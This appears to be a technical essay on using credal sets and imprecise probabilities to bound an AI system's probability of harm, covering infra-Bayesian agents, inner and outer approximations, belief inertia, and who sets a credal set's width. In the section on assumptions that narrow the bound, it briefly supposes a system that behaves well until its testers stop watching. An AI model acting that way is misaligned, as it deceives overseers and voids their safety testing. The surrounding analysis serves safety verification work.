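Rectangularity also has a defence in decision theory. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that the preferences of people who follow Gamma-maximin stay consistent over time exactly when their set of priors is rectangular and they update each prior by Bayes' rule. Without rectangularity, preferences can reverse, as they did with the two urns in the discussion of Seidenfeld's sequential argument. The set there was not rectangular, because every extra black marble in one urn meant one fewer in the other, and a Gamma-maximiser who wanted to bet at the start refused after learning which urn it was.

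Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, which keeps such sets and changes the update rule instead. They wanted a theory for agents whose world is too complicated to be among their hypotheses, partly because it contains the agents themselves. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest to Knightian uncertainty. The agent chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value.

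Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a payoff f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b

After an observation, each member's λ and μ keep only the weight that the member gave to what happened. The update adds to the member's offset the value that the agent's plan would have had in the cases that did not happen. A final step rescales all the members together.

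In the urn example, let x be the share of black marbles in urn X, so that urn Y's share is 1 − x. The bet is worth 4x − 1 if the urn is X and 3 − 4x if it is Y. When the agent learns that the urn is X, the offset becomes (3 − 4x)/2, because urn Y had a probability of one half and the plan was to bet there too. Before rescaling, betting is worth

(4x − 1)/2 + (3 − 4x)/2 = 1

for every x. Refusing is worth only the offset, which could be as low as −0.5, so the agent bets as planned.

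This consistency has the same drawback as committing to a plan in the two-hospital example, because even after learning that the urn is X, the agent still counts what would have happened with urn Y. The offset also depends on the payoffs, so two agencies that start with the same set and see the same evidence may end up with different sets if they value outcomes differently.

### The experiments of May 2026

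*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working reinforcement learning agents of this kind. An agent given a set with only one member behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

They then tested an agent on two gambling arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step, between 30% and 70% for arm 1 and between 40% and 80% for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if arm 1 had paid more often for a long time, since an adversary might be luring it to that arm. The classical agents in this test were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some chose arm 1. The researchers acknowledge that a classical agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2, so the comparison provides little evidence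 about Bayesian agents in general.

In a harder test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky, while each classical agent assigned a prior probability to that. Regret is the expected shortfall in reward compared with a policy that knows the true world.

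| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, it was far too cautious. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means it pulled that arm about 99 times. The Bayesian agent lost roughly 15 per run on average to catastrophes there, less than half of what the infra-Bayesian agent lost through caution.

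A less extreme prior would probably have protected the Bayesian agent too. The regret figures imply that the trap carried a 1% chance of losing 1,000 on each pull, an average loss of 10. An agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often, and assigned risky worlds a 5% probability, would value that arm at 0.7 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.2. So it would choose the other arm, worth 0.3.

All of these tests repeat a single decision. Unlike the robot, which enters a new state when it speeds up, the agent never changes its state by acting, so the experiments barely test how infra-Bayesian agents plan over several steps. The researchers leave problems that require such planning to future work.

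## Whether the computed number is really an upper bound

The upper probability is the highest probability of harm that any member of the credal set gives, and software often has no time to examine every member. If it examines only some of them and reports the highest probability it finds, the result is an inner approximation, which can equal the true upper probability or fall below it but can never exceed it. An outer bound is never below the true upper probability but may be far above it. A verifier that enforces a ceiling on the probability of harm needs an outer bound before it can permit anything, and *Lower Bound Bayesian Networks* (2012) likewise argues that only outer approximations allow prudent decisions.

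Verifying the bound is easy when the set is a short list of models, even with all their mixtures added, because the verifier only has to check the listed models. It is harder when ranges or constraints define the set, because there is usually no short list to check.

### Twenty unknown parameters

Suppose a system's probability of harm is the average of 20 parameters, each of which could be anything from 0 to 1. The upper probability is 1, because all the parameters could be 1. A verifier that tries 10,000 random settings, drawing each parameter uniformly, will typically report a maximum just under 0.75. The average of 20 independent draws has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.065, so the highest of 10,000 averages is usually less than four standard deviations above 0.5. Trying a million settings raises the maximum to about 0.8. Finding one setting above 0.9 would take more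 than two trillion tries on average.

A search that raises one parameter at a time and keeps every change that increases the harm would reach 1 almost immediately. It works because the harm rises with every parameter. In a more complicated model, the search can get stuck at a setting that no small change makes worse, while a very different setting is far more dangerous. (The guardrail that looks for a cautious theory has this problem whenever there are too many theories to check one by one.)

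Stopping a calculation early can also give a number below the true upper probability. The usual way to solve the robust Bellman equation starts at 0 and works upwards. Suppose that, in the worst case, a machine causes harm with probability 0.0001 at each step, finishes safely with probability 0.0001, and otherwise carries on. The two endings are equally likely, so the upper probability of harm is 0.5. The first pass gives 0.0001 and the second gives just under 0.0002. Software that stops once a pass changes the answer by less than 0.0001 would stop after the second pass, with a number about 2,500 times too low.

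The remedy is to run the calculation again with the unfinished state starting at 1, so that the numbers fall towards the answer. After 1,000 passes the two runs give 0.09 and 0.91, and after 50,000 both are within 0.0001 of 0.5. But the second run may stay at 1 if some choice of probabilities from the credal set keeps the machine running forever.

### Ensembles used as credal sets

Many credal classifiers consist of several neural networks, called an ensemble, and use the highest probability any of them gives as the upper probability. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, built such a classifier for text. For each aspect of a restaurant review, such as the service or the food, five small predictors attached to one language model estimate the probability that the review praises it. The lowest and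 highest estimates form an interval, which the paper describes as conservative. The classifier then computes the exact range of its final score from these intervals.

Suppose the score is 2a − b, and the five predictors' estimates range from 0.6 to 0.8 for a and from 0.3 to 0.5 for b. The highest score within those intervals is 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. But if a sixth predictor that fitted the training data equally well put a at 0.9, the score could reach 1.5. So 1.3 is an upper bound only over the range of the five estimates. The predictors also share a language model, so they may all make the same errors. Their disagreement is still useful for deciding which cases people should check. On restaurant reviews, its correlation with errors was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary ensemble.

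Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, define the intended set as all networks that fit the training data well enough compared with the best one. They point out that ordinary ensemble members cluster near the best fit and so represent this set poorly. Their method initializes each network to assign almost all probability to one class, which varies between networks, and stops training each at a different quality of fit. The resulting sets could be made to contain the distribution of human annotators' answers much more often than those of some rival ensembles. They leave open how many networks are needed to approximate the intended set accurately.

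Training even ten networks takes a lot of compute when the models are large. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one trained network and adds a constant to its score for each class, as long as the fit to the training data stays good enough. Finding the highest probability over all such shifts is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. Finding the lowest is not convex, but an upper probability of harm requires only the highest. The paper's experiments mostly shift one class at a time, which is easier still. However, a shift moves the score for "dangerous" by the same amount on every input, so it cannot reproduce a network that matches the original on all the familiar inputs and differs sharply on a strange one. Even an exact maximum over the shifts may therefore be too low for the set of all plausible networks.

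A guarantee can also be relative to another approximation. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) widen a single network's predictions until, on average, they understate a larger reference model's risk estimates by no more than a chosen amount. One of their reference models uses the hull of three networks' predictions as its credal set. If all three networks underestimate a danger, the widened predictions underestimate it too, even though the guarantee holds.

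Löhr and colleagues state in their October 2026 paper on risk-averse decisions that computing exact bounds over all networks is infeasible, so every practical credal predictor has to approximate them. The credal sets they built from similar training cases avoid this problem because a formula gives the bounds.

### Methods that err on the safe side

The repairer in the previous section got hurt with probability p(1 − p), where p was fixed but could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The true upper probability is 0.25, and several standard methods give different numbers for it.

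| Method | Reported maximum |
|---|---|
| Trying p = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.81 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.41 |
| Branch and bound, 8 pieces | 0.30 |
| Branch and bound, 80 pieces | 0.255 |

Interval arithmetic replaces every quantity with its range and combines the extremes. Both p and 1 − p can be as high as 0.9, so the upper bound on their product is 0.9 × 0.9. This method is fast and its bound is never too low, but it can be too high because p and 1 − p cannot both be high at once.

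Linear relaxation replaces a curved function with straight lines that lie above it. Write y for 1 − p. Since p is at most 0.9 and y is at least 0.1, the product (0.9 − p)(y − 0.1) is never negative, which rearranges to

p·y ≤ 0.1p + 0.9y − 0.09

The same inequality holds with p and y swapped. The two inequalities and the constraint p + y = 1 give a linear program whose maximum is 0.41, at p = 0.5. Neural network verifiers use the same idea for units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs between −1 and 1, the straight line above this function allows an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, where the real output is 0. This slack carries over to the next layer, where more is added, so the bound for a deep network can become too loose to be useful.

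Branch and bound divides the range into pieces and computes an outer bound for each. With pieces of width 0.1, the highest bound is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, for the piece from 0.4 to 0.5. The verifier can discard the piece from 0.1 to 0.2, whose bound is 0.18, because p = 0.5 already gives 0.25. It then divides the remaining pieces further. With enough time, the bound gets arbitrarily close to the true maximum, but with 20 parameters, halving every range once produces about a million boxes. If the verifier stops early, the bound is still valid but may be loose.

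Probabilistic programs, which draw random numbers as they run, allow a similar approach. The verifier runs the program on whole boxes of possible random numbers and adds up the probability of every box it cannot prove harmless. It also has to stop following a loop at some point and count the remaining probability as harm. If a loop repeats with probability 1/2 each time, about 0.001 remains after ten repetitions. Getting the bound below one in a million takes at least 20 repetitions, and each one may multiply the number of boxes.

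Even these methods can give a bound that is slightly too low if the computer rounds to the nearest number, so carefully written software rounds upper bounds up. A dual certificate, like the two weights in the fault-and-monitor example, lets someone else check the bound without trusting the software.

### Exact answers in credal networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. A credal network replaces the exact probabilities in these tables with credal sets. In *CREPO*, a collection of test problems for credal networks, Cabañas and Antonucci (2021) explain that exact inference is NP-hard and can remain so even for simple diagrams. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) proves NP-hardness for polytrees, in which at most one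 path connects any two variables.

The computed number also depends on how independence is defined. According to *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013), updating is NP-hard even in trees if independence has to hold under every distribution in the set, but takes polynomial time under epistemic irrelevance, a weaker condition close to Walley's. The weaker condition admits more distributions, so the upper probability computed under it is an upper bound on the one computed under the stronger condition.

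Algorithms for larger networks therefore approximate the upper probability, either from above or from below. Cabañas and Antonucci tested a method that repeatedly merges the two closest extreme points of a set into their midpoint. The midpoint lies inside the original set, so the result is an inner approximation, and the upper probability computed from it can be too low to bound the harm. Keeping ten points made the calculation about 87 times faster, with a typical error of only 0.0011 in that unsafe direction.

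Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, took the other direction. In their example, at most 10% of patients have a severe strain of a disease. These patients test positive with probability 0.5 and show symptoms with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The decision rule is to treat patients if the test and the symptoms agree. The harm is leaving a severe case untreated, and their method gives an upper bound of 0.07 on its probability.

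The exact answer is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If v is the probability of symptoms, the test and symptoms disagree with probability 0.5(1 − v) + 0.5v, which is 0.5 for every v. The method relaxes the problem by letting v take one value after a positive test and another after a negative one. It uses 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, which gives 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07. A rectangular set allows the same freedom. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) describes an outer method for a related kind of model that can detect, with no extra computation, whether the repeated choices agree. If they all do, the answer is exact.

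Wijk and colleagues compared inner and outer methods on 768 questions from CREPO that were small enough to solve exactly.

| Method | Average gap from the exact answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxLP, an established inner method | 0.0523 too low | 384 ms |
| Their greedy search (inner) | 0.0432 too low | 46 ms |
| Their relaxation (outer) | 0.0018 too high | 2 ms |
| Best of 30 versions of the relaxation (outer) | 0.0015 too high | 209 ms |

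The times for their methods exclude preparation, which took 6 ms for the single versions and 618 ms for the set of 30. The exact method took 626 ms. So the safe answer was closer and faster here, although these are small, randomly generated networks. On 192 harder questions, the exact method ran out of memory, and the single relaxation was on average 0.022 above the best of 30. On a network with 70 variables, the greedy search and the relaxation were about 0.09 apart, and the true answer could have been anywhere between them. Even the gap of 0.0018 would be too large for a verifier with a ceiling of 0.001.

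A method also needs a proof before anyone treats its result as an outer bound. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, give an example in which the result is too low. Restated in terms of harm, a system is in one of four states, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and the upper probabilities of harm in these states are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The exact upper probability of harm is 0.48, but one natural way of turning the intervals into a belief function gives 0.46. They prove that another way is always conservative when the intervals meet a certain condition, but find that its results are often too wide to be useful.

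### What sampling can establish

An inner approximation is enough to justify refusing an action, because if one member of the credal set gives a probability of harm above the ceiling, the true upper probability is above it too. Engineers can also use that member as a counterexample to see what goes wrong. The search is uninformative only if it finds no such member, as with the tests of AI models that Dalrymple criticised. Sampling also works for models far too large for any of the safe methods, since it only requires running them.

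Scenario methods, which come from control engineering, attach a confidence statement to the samples. Suppose a verifier draws N settings independently from some distribution and reports the highest probability of harm among them. If more than a share ε of the settings gave a higher probability, all N draws would have to miss that share, which happens with probability at most

(1 − ε)^N

With 10,000 draws and ε = 0.0003, this is about 5%. So we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of settings are worse than the one the verifier reported. In the 20-parameter example, that would be correct, but the true maximum would still be 1.

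The 0.03% is a share of the sampling distribution, which the verifier chose. If the verifier had instead set each parameter to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the highest value in 10,000 draws would typically have been 0.9, with the same confidence statement. An agency that believes in its sampling distribution can use the statement to bound its averaged probability of harm, by adding 0.0003 to the reported maximum. But if the agency adopted a credal set because it had no such distribution, the statement does not bound the upper probability.

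### What each number may be called

The ranking of verifiers by Dalrymple and colleagues suggests how to label these results.

| Level | Method | Suitable name for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Tests, including automated searches for failures | Highest probability found |
| 6 and 7 | Sampling that would eventually cover everything | Estimate of the upper probability |
| 8 | The same, with a limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time | Estimate with a stated margin |
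| 9 | A sound bound | Upper bound |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check | Upper bound with a readable proof |

Dalrymple and colleagues count levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. An update to the original ARIA plan would also have accepted level 7, because that level combines eventual coverage with adversarial search. For a credal set, a bound counts as level 8 only if it limits how much higher the harm could be in the unexamined part of the set. A scenario statement doesn't meet this condition, because it limits only the size of that part.

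Verifiers should report both an inner and an outer figure. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) computes both and uses branch and bound to narrow the gap between them. If the outer figure is at or below the ceiling, the verifier can permit the action. If the inner figure is above the ceiling, it should refuse. In the treatment example, the inner figure is 0.05 and the outer figure is 0.07, so if the ceiling is 0.06, the verifier should refuse for now and keep computing. It would not need more patient records to decide, because the gap comes from the relaxation. If the ceiling were 0.04, more computing would be pointless, and the hospital would need evidence that the severe strain is rarer, or a better rule for deciding whom to treat.

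## Whether an honestly wide set permits anything

An upper probability that is close to 1 for every action is useless to a verifier, even if it is computed perfectly. An agency with an honestly wide set may have to refuse everything, so O'Hagan's objection to p-boxes applies to credal sets in general. In the exploding-bandit experiment, the guardrail with the most inclusive set blocked almost every arm.

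### Why a clean record may change nothing

Suppose a system causes harm at some unknown rate, the same on every run, and the agency's set contains every prior over that rate. One of these priors puts all its weight on a rate of 0.9. Bayes' rule only moves weight between rates that already have some, so after any number of clean runs this prior still gives harm a probability of 0.9 on the next run. Other priors put all their weight on 0.99, 0.999 and so on. No number below 1 is an upper bound on all the resulting probabilities, so the upper probability of harm stays at 1 however many clean runs there are.

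Excluding priors that are certain does not help. A prior can put almost all its weight on a rate of 0.5 and spread the remaining 10^-300 evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. A thousand clean runs have a probability of about 10^-301 if the rate is 0.5, and about one in a thousand on average over the even spread. Multiplying by the prior weights leaves about 99% of the posterior on 0.5. A longer record would overcome this prior, but the set also contains priors with an even smaller remainder, and others that concentrate on 0.999.

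The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves the same for two hypotheses. If a test result is 1,000 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one, it divides the odds of danger by 1,000. Someone who started at a million to one in favor of danger ends at a thousand to one. If the starting odds can be anything, so can the final odds, and the probability of danger still ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

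Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia affects almost every belief of people who use credal sets to respect their evidence. If the set must include every prior compatible with the evidence, it has to start with nearly all priors, because there is hardly any evidence yet. People can avoid inertia by leaving some priors out, but that choice is largely subjective, and Vallinder thinks it gives up much of their advantage over a Bayesian who picks one prior. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that inertia can make beliefs depend on whether someone thought of a possibility before or after getting the evidence. Two agencies with the same test records and the same list of harms might then report different bounds.

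### Near-ignorance and imperfect records

Walley's imprecise beta model avoids inertia because it constrains the probabilities of some events, even though it lets the probability of harm on the next run lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With s = 2, for example, the prior probability that the first run causes harm and the second does not is at most 1/6, whereas the set of all priors allows 1/4. Walley calls this near-ignorance, and it commits the agency to just enough for a clean record to lower the bound.

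Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, proved that Trojani's result, that any chance of misrecording outcomes prevents learning, holds for near-ignorance in general. In their example, doctors estimate what share of a population has a disease, using a test with known, nonzero rates of false negatives and false positives. If the doctors start from near-ignorance, the probability that the next person is ill still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of results, however small the error rates are. More generally, if the data have a positive probability under every possible value of the unknown share, any quantity that had a vacuous range before the data keeps it afterwards.

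A safety log shows why. Suppose the log misses a harm with probability ε and never raises a false alarm, and a prior gives harm a probability of t on the first run. After a clean entry, the probability that the run was really harmful is

εt / (1 − t + εt)

If ε is zero, so is this probability. If ε is one in a billion and t is 1 − 10^-12, the probability is 99.9%, because under this prior a missed harm is far more probable than a harmless run. Near-ignorance allows t to be arbitrarily close to 1, so for every log that can miss a harm, the set contains a prior under which missed harms are the likely explanation for all the clean entries.

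A prior could explain away a million clean entries only if it started with odds of more than about 10^9,000,000 to one on harm, which nobody believes. If the agency caps t at 0.99, a million clean entries reduce the upper probability of harm on the next run to about two in a million, almost exactly as with a perfect log. Piatti and colleagues point out that excluding the extreme priors means giving up near-ignorance, and suggest that researchers develop models that start from slightly stronger beliefs. The cap is a very weak belief of this kind, but the agency has to hold it before seeing any data.

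### Treating a vacuous bound as information

Walley wasn't troubled by inertia. According to the encyclopedia, he thought a vacuous model was appropriate for complete ignorance but didn't expect it to be much use in practice, whereas he thought models that are only close to vacuous can give reasonable answers. The philosopher James Joyce also accepts inertia in some cases. On this view, an upper probability of 1 correctly represents the agency's complete ignorance, and the agency should respond by gathering data or restricting the system. Ferson said much the same to O'Hagan about vacuous p-boxes.

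But an agency whose set contains every prior could gather data forever without lowering its bound. The advice helps only if data can narrow the set, and data rarely narrow a set by strict logic alone. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) gives the example of an urn from which someone has drawn a million balls, half of them black. The draws strictly rule out only two possibilities, that all the balls are black and that all are white.

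One remedy is to discard priors under which the observed evidence was very surprising, as *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) suggests people may do. The prior that puts all its weight on a 0.9 harm rate gave a thousand clean runs a probability of 10^-1000, so it would be among the first discarded. Likelihood ambiguity sets and the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues already work this way. The agency then needs a cut-off for how surprising the evidence can be under a prior before that prior is discarded, and the cut-off determines the bound.

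Refusing can also do harm, as with the power grid, and capping the added harm does not solve this when the set is vacuous. Suppose floods kill people in a town in 5% of years, and a new AI could issue warnings but might also cause deaths through false alarms. If the agency's set is vacuous about the AI, the upper probability of added harm is 95%, so the agency refuses the AI and accepts the 5% risk every year. If the agency also knew nothing about the floods, the upper probability of added harm would be the same whether it left the AI off or switched it on. Refusal is a sensible default when the agency understands the outcomes without the system much better than the outcomes with it. It is harder to defend when the known harm is severe and the agency has no plan to learn about the system.

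### Matching the width to the stakes

A second answer is that an agency can use different sets for different purposes. In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982), Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed that people rank the possible distributions by reliability, meaning how well the evidence supports them, then drop those below some threshold and apply Gamma-maximin to the rest. Weirich explains in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* that the threshold depends on how much risk a person is willing to take of excluding the correct distribution.

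Hill's version uses nested sets. Larger sets support fewer claims, but people can hold those claims with more confidence. Higher-stakes decisions require more confidence and therefore larger sets. Suppose an agency has three such sets for an AI's probability of harm, and three tasks in which the possible loss is 50 times the gain.

| Task | Set | Probability of harm | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
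| Gain 1, loss 50 | Low confidence | 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.75 |
| Gain 1,000, loss 50,000 | Medium confidence | 0.05% to 1.5% | 250 |
| Gain 1 million, loss 50 million | High confidence | 0 to 30% | −14 million |

The agency permits the first two tasks and refuses the third. With a single set, it would have to treat all three alike, because the ceiling is 2% for each. Hill sees a further benefit in having experts supply the nested sets while policymakers decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires.

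Climate scientists already grade their claims like this. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites a 2021 assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The assessment assigns high confidence to the claim that the warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence to the claim that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

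For AI, grading mostly helps with minor uses. When a catastrophe is possible, the agency has to use the largest set, which may be nearly vacuous, so it would again refuse permission. A developer could also split the third task into a million copies of the first and get permission for each, even though the total gain and loss would be the same. The agency therefore has to judge the stakes of a whole deployment.

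### Weighting the distributions by their fit

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1. After an observation, they multiply each weight by the probability its distribution gave that observation, then rescale so the highest weight is 1. This overcomes inertia, since after a thousand runs without harm, a distribution with a harm rate of 0.9 has a weight of about 10^-1000.

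In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. The fall breaks either one cupcake or ten, depending on the height of the stairs, and the customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. An option's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best available payoff. For each option, the robot multiplies the expected regret under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight. It then chooses the option whose highest weighted regret is lowest.

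| Option | Regret if one is broken | Regret if ten are broken | Highest, equal weights | Highest after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,900 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Open the box and check | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

With equal weights, the robot checks. Then a passer-by says that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 90% if one cupcake is broken and about 35% if ten are, so the weight of the ten-broken hypothesis falls to about 0.39 and the robot continues. With an unweighted set, both hypotheses would still count fully, so the robot would still check.

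Regret is awkward for a verifier because adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones. If someone adds an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing, the highest regret with equal weights is 10,000 for continuing and 14,999 for checking, so the robot continues even though it has learned nothing new about the cupcakes. A developer could therefore change the verdict on one proposal by submitting a riskier one alongside it.

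Some ways of grading distributions largely bring back the exact weights that credal sets were supposed to avoid, as a precise Bayesian may suspect. Weirich notes that Gärdenfors and Sahlin encourage readers to think of a distribution's reliability as its likelihood of being the correct one. Halpern and Leung's two weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.72 and 0.28, which is what a Bayesian with equal priors would calculate. But Halpern and Leung take the highest weighted regret instead of an average, and they can give infinitely many distributions a weight of 1 each, which no probability distribution could do.

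Hill's nested sets only need to be ordered by confidence, without numerical weights on the distributions. But the agency still has to defend each boundary that decides a case. If the medium-confidence set ended at 2.5% instead of 1.5%, for example, the agency would refuse the second task.

### Lyon's reply

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, thinks inertia comes from taking a mathematical model too literally. People's beliefs usually have vague boundaries, while a credal set has exact ones. He discusses a case from Susanna Rinard, in which someone knows nothing about an urn and assigns a probability range of 0 to 1 to the hypothesis that all its marbles are green. However many green marbles they draw, the range stays the same. Starting from a narrower range would solve this, but any particular range seems arbitrary.

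A fuzzy set, in which distributions can belong to different degrees, helps only partly. Drawing green marbles can shift the bulk of the set towards 1 even if its edges stay at 0 and 1. But if every value starts with the same degree of membership, nothing shifts, and any other starting shape is again arbitrary. Lyon concludes that someone with no evidence should have no degree of belief, so a credal set has nothing to represent. Once they have some evidence, their belief takes some form, and a set can begin to model it. He assumes without argument that beliefs should match the character of the evidence in this way.

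This is a plausible account of belief, but it is of little use to a verifier. An agency with no degree of belief about a harm has no grounds for permission, so in practice it refuses, as it would with a bound of 1. Lyon's view makes a difference later, once the agency has some evidence, because the agency can then start from a narrower set instead of carrying a vacuous one forward. Lyon doesn't explain which set to start from, and he leaves open whether a complete answer exists.

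### Assumptions that narrow the bound

Most learning from a record requires exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the runs doesn't matter. Without it, the set can include priors under which seeing a coin land heads makes tails almost certain on the next toss. Bradley (2022) calls these anti-inductive priors in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*. The equivalent for safety is a system that behaves well until its testers stop watching. Exchangeability over an unlimited series of runs rules out both, but it doesn't lower the bound by itself. The fixed unknown rate at the start of this section already satisfied it, and the upper probability stayed at 1.

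The agency also has to limit how much evidence it can take to shift a prior. Bradley sets this limit with a learning rate that plays the same role as Walley's s, and concludes that inertia is not a problem for a large class of credal sets. The agency could instead require the priors to be fairly smooth, for instance by allowing no harm rate more than 100 times the prior density of any other. A million clean runs then reduce the upper probability that the rate exceeds one in 100,000 to about 0.45%.

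Exchangeability is hard to defend for an open-ended AI deployment, because updates, new users and attackers keep changing the conditions. Halpern and Leung warn that their weights are appropriate only if the source of the observations is stable. An agency might defend the assumption for one version of a model over a few weeks of ordinary use, which would justify a bound for about that long.

Smoothness across situations is also doubtful. If a delivery robot is safe at 1 metre per second and at 1.2, physics gives some reason to expect it to be safe at 1.1. With a language model, a small change in wording can turn a refusal into compliance, so a safe response to one prompt may be little evidence of safety on similar prompts.

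The assumption of limited dependence, which lowered the bound for two safeguards from 0.001 to 0.00005, is hard to defend for copies of one AI model because they share the same faults. It is easier to defend for an AI paired with a mechanical safeguard.

A restricted operating domain can make beliefs about the AI unnecessary. Suppose an AI controls a drug pump with a mechanical stop that prevents overdoses, and the stop fails with probability at most 10^-5 whatever the AI does. An overdose requires the stop to fail, so its upper probability is at most 10^-5 even if the agency's set is vacuous about the AI. If the agency's ceiling is one in 10,000, it can permit the pump without testing the AI's judgement. It would still need a separate bound for doses that are too low, which the stop does not prevent. A general assistant that can write software, send messages and spend money has no comparable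 stop for most of the harm it could do, though a bank can cap its spending.

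## Who chooses the width and how the choice can be checked

Suppose a developer and a regulator agree that the best estimate of a system's probability of harm is 0.001 and that the highest acceptable upper probability is 0.01. They also agree to contaminate the estimate, allowing a probability ε that it is worthless. The developer thinks an ε of 0.005 is enough, which gives an upper probability of about 0.006. The regulator wants 0.02, which gives about 0.021. The system is therefore acceptable only under the developer's choice, although the two disagree only about ε, which no one has measured.

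The developer and the regulator both have an interest in how wide the credal set is. The developer earns money only if the system runs, so it benefits from a narrow set. The regulator gets little credit for a useful system and a lot of blame for an accident, so a wide set is its safer choice whatever the evidence.

### Who could choose

The developer knows the system best, including which tests it nearly failed. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* lists several proposals that put the burden of proof on developers for this reason, such as safety cases that developers write themselves. But a developer that knows of a weakness has a reason to leave it out of the credal set.

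A regulator can apply one published width, ε, to everybody, which is predictable and hard to negotiate down. But the regulator may see only a system's outputs, and a single ε would be the same for a drug pump with a mechanical stop as for a general assistant.

An independent assessor has no direct stake in whether a system is permitted and can build up a track record over many systems. This works only if the developer doesn't choose and pay the assessor, since assessors who use narrow credal sets would then get more work. The regulator could assign assessors at random and pay them from a levy.

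The people who would suffer the harm have the strongest claim to a say. Ammann wants ARIA's programme to study deliberation over acceptable risk, including bargaining when preferences are only partly known. That deliberation bears more directly on the ceiling for acceptable risk than on the width of the credal set. Residents near a plant can judge whether a 1% risk is too high, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the engineers' model has a 0.5% chance of being worthless.

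But it is partly a value judgement how sure the agency should be that its set covers the truth. With Hill's nested sets, that judgement could be made and the ceiling set through a public process, while assessors built the sets and the developer only supplied evidence.

### Checks against data

If the true distribution is known for some cases, an agency can count how often the set contains it. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) uses this idea to build sets, training a predictor on one part of the data and using the rest to decide how large its sets must be. The method needs a whole distribution for each case, such as the spread of answers from many human annotators, so it can't be applied directly to an accident log that records only whether harm occurred.

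With such a log, the agency can compare totals. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls interval forecasts imprecisely calibrated if

sum of lower probabilities ≤ number of events ≤ sum of upper probabilities

A verifier that permits 1,000 actions, each with an upper probability of 0.002, fails the criterion if more than two of them cause harm. Seven harms would be strong evidence that the credal set is too narrow, but three would be weak evidence, because there would be a 32% chance of three or more even if each action independently had a 0.002 chance of harm. The criterion cannot detect a set that is too wide, since a vacuous forecast always passes.

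Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) checks whether any mixture of the set's members is calibrated, meaning that events given a 2% probability happen 2% of the time. A neural network learns the best mixture from separate data, with weights that may differ from case to case. The test then repeatedly generates artificial outcomes from that mixture. At the 5% level, it rejects the set if the calibration error on the real outcomes exceeds the error in 95% of the repetitions. The earlier *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) searched for a single mixture for all cases.

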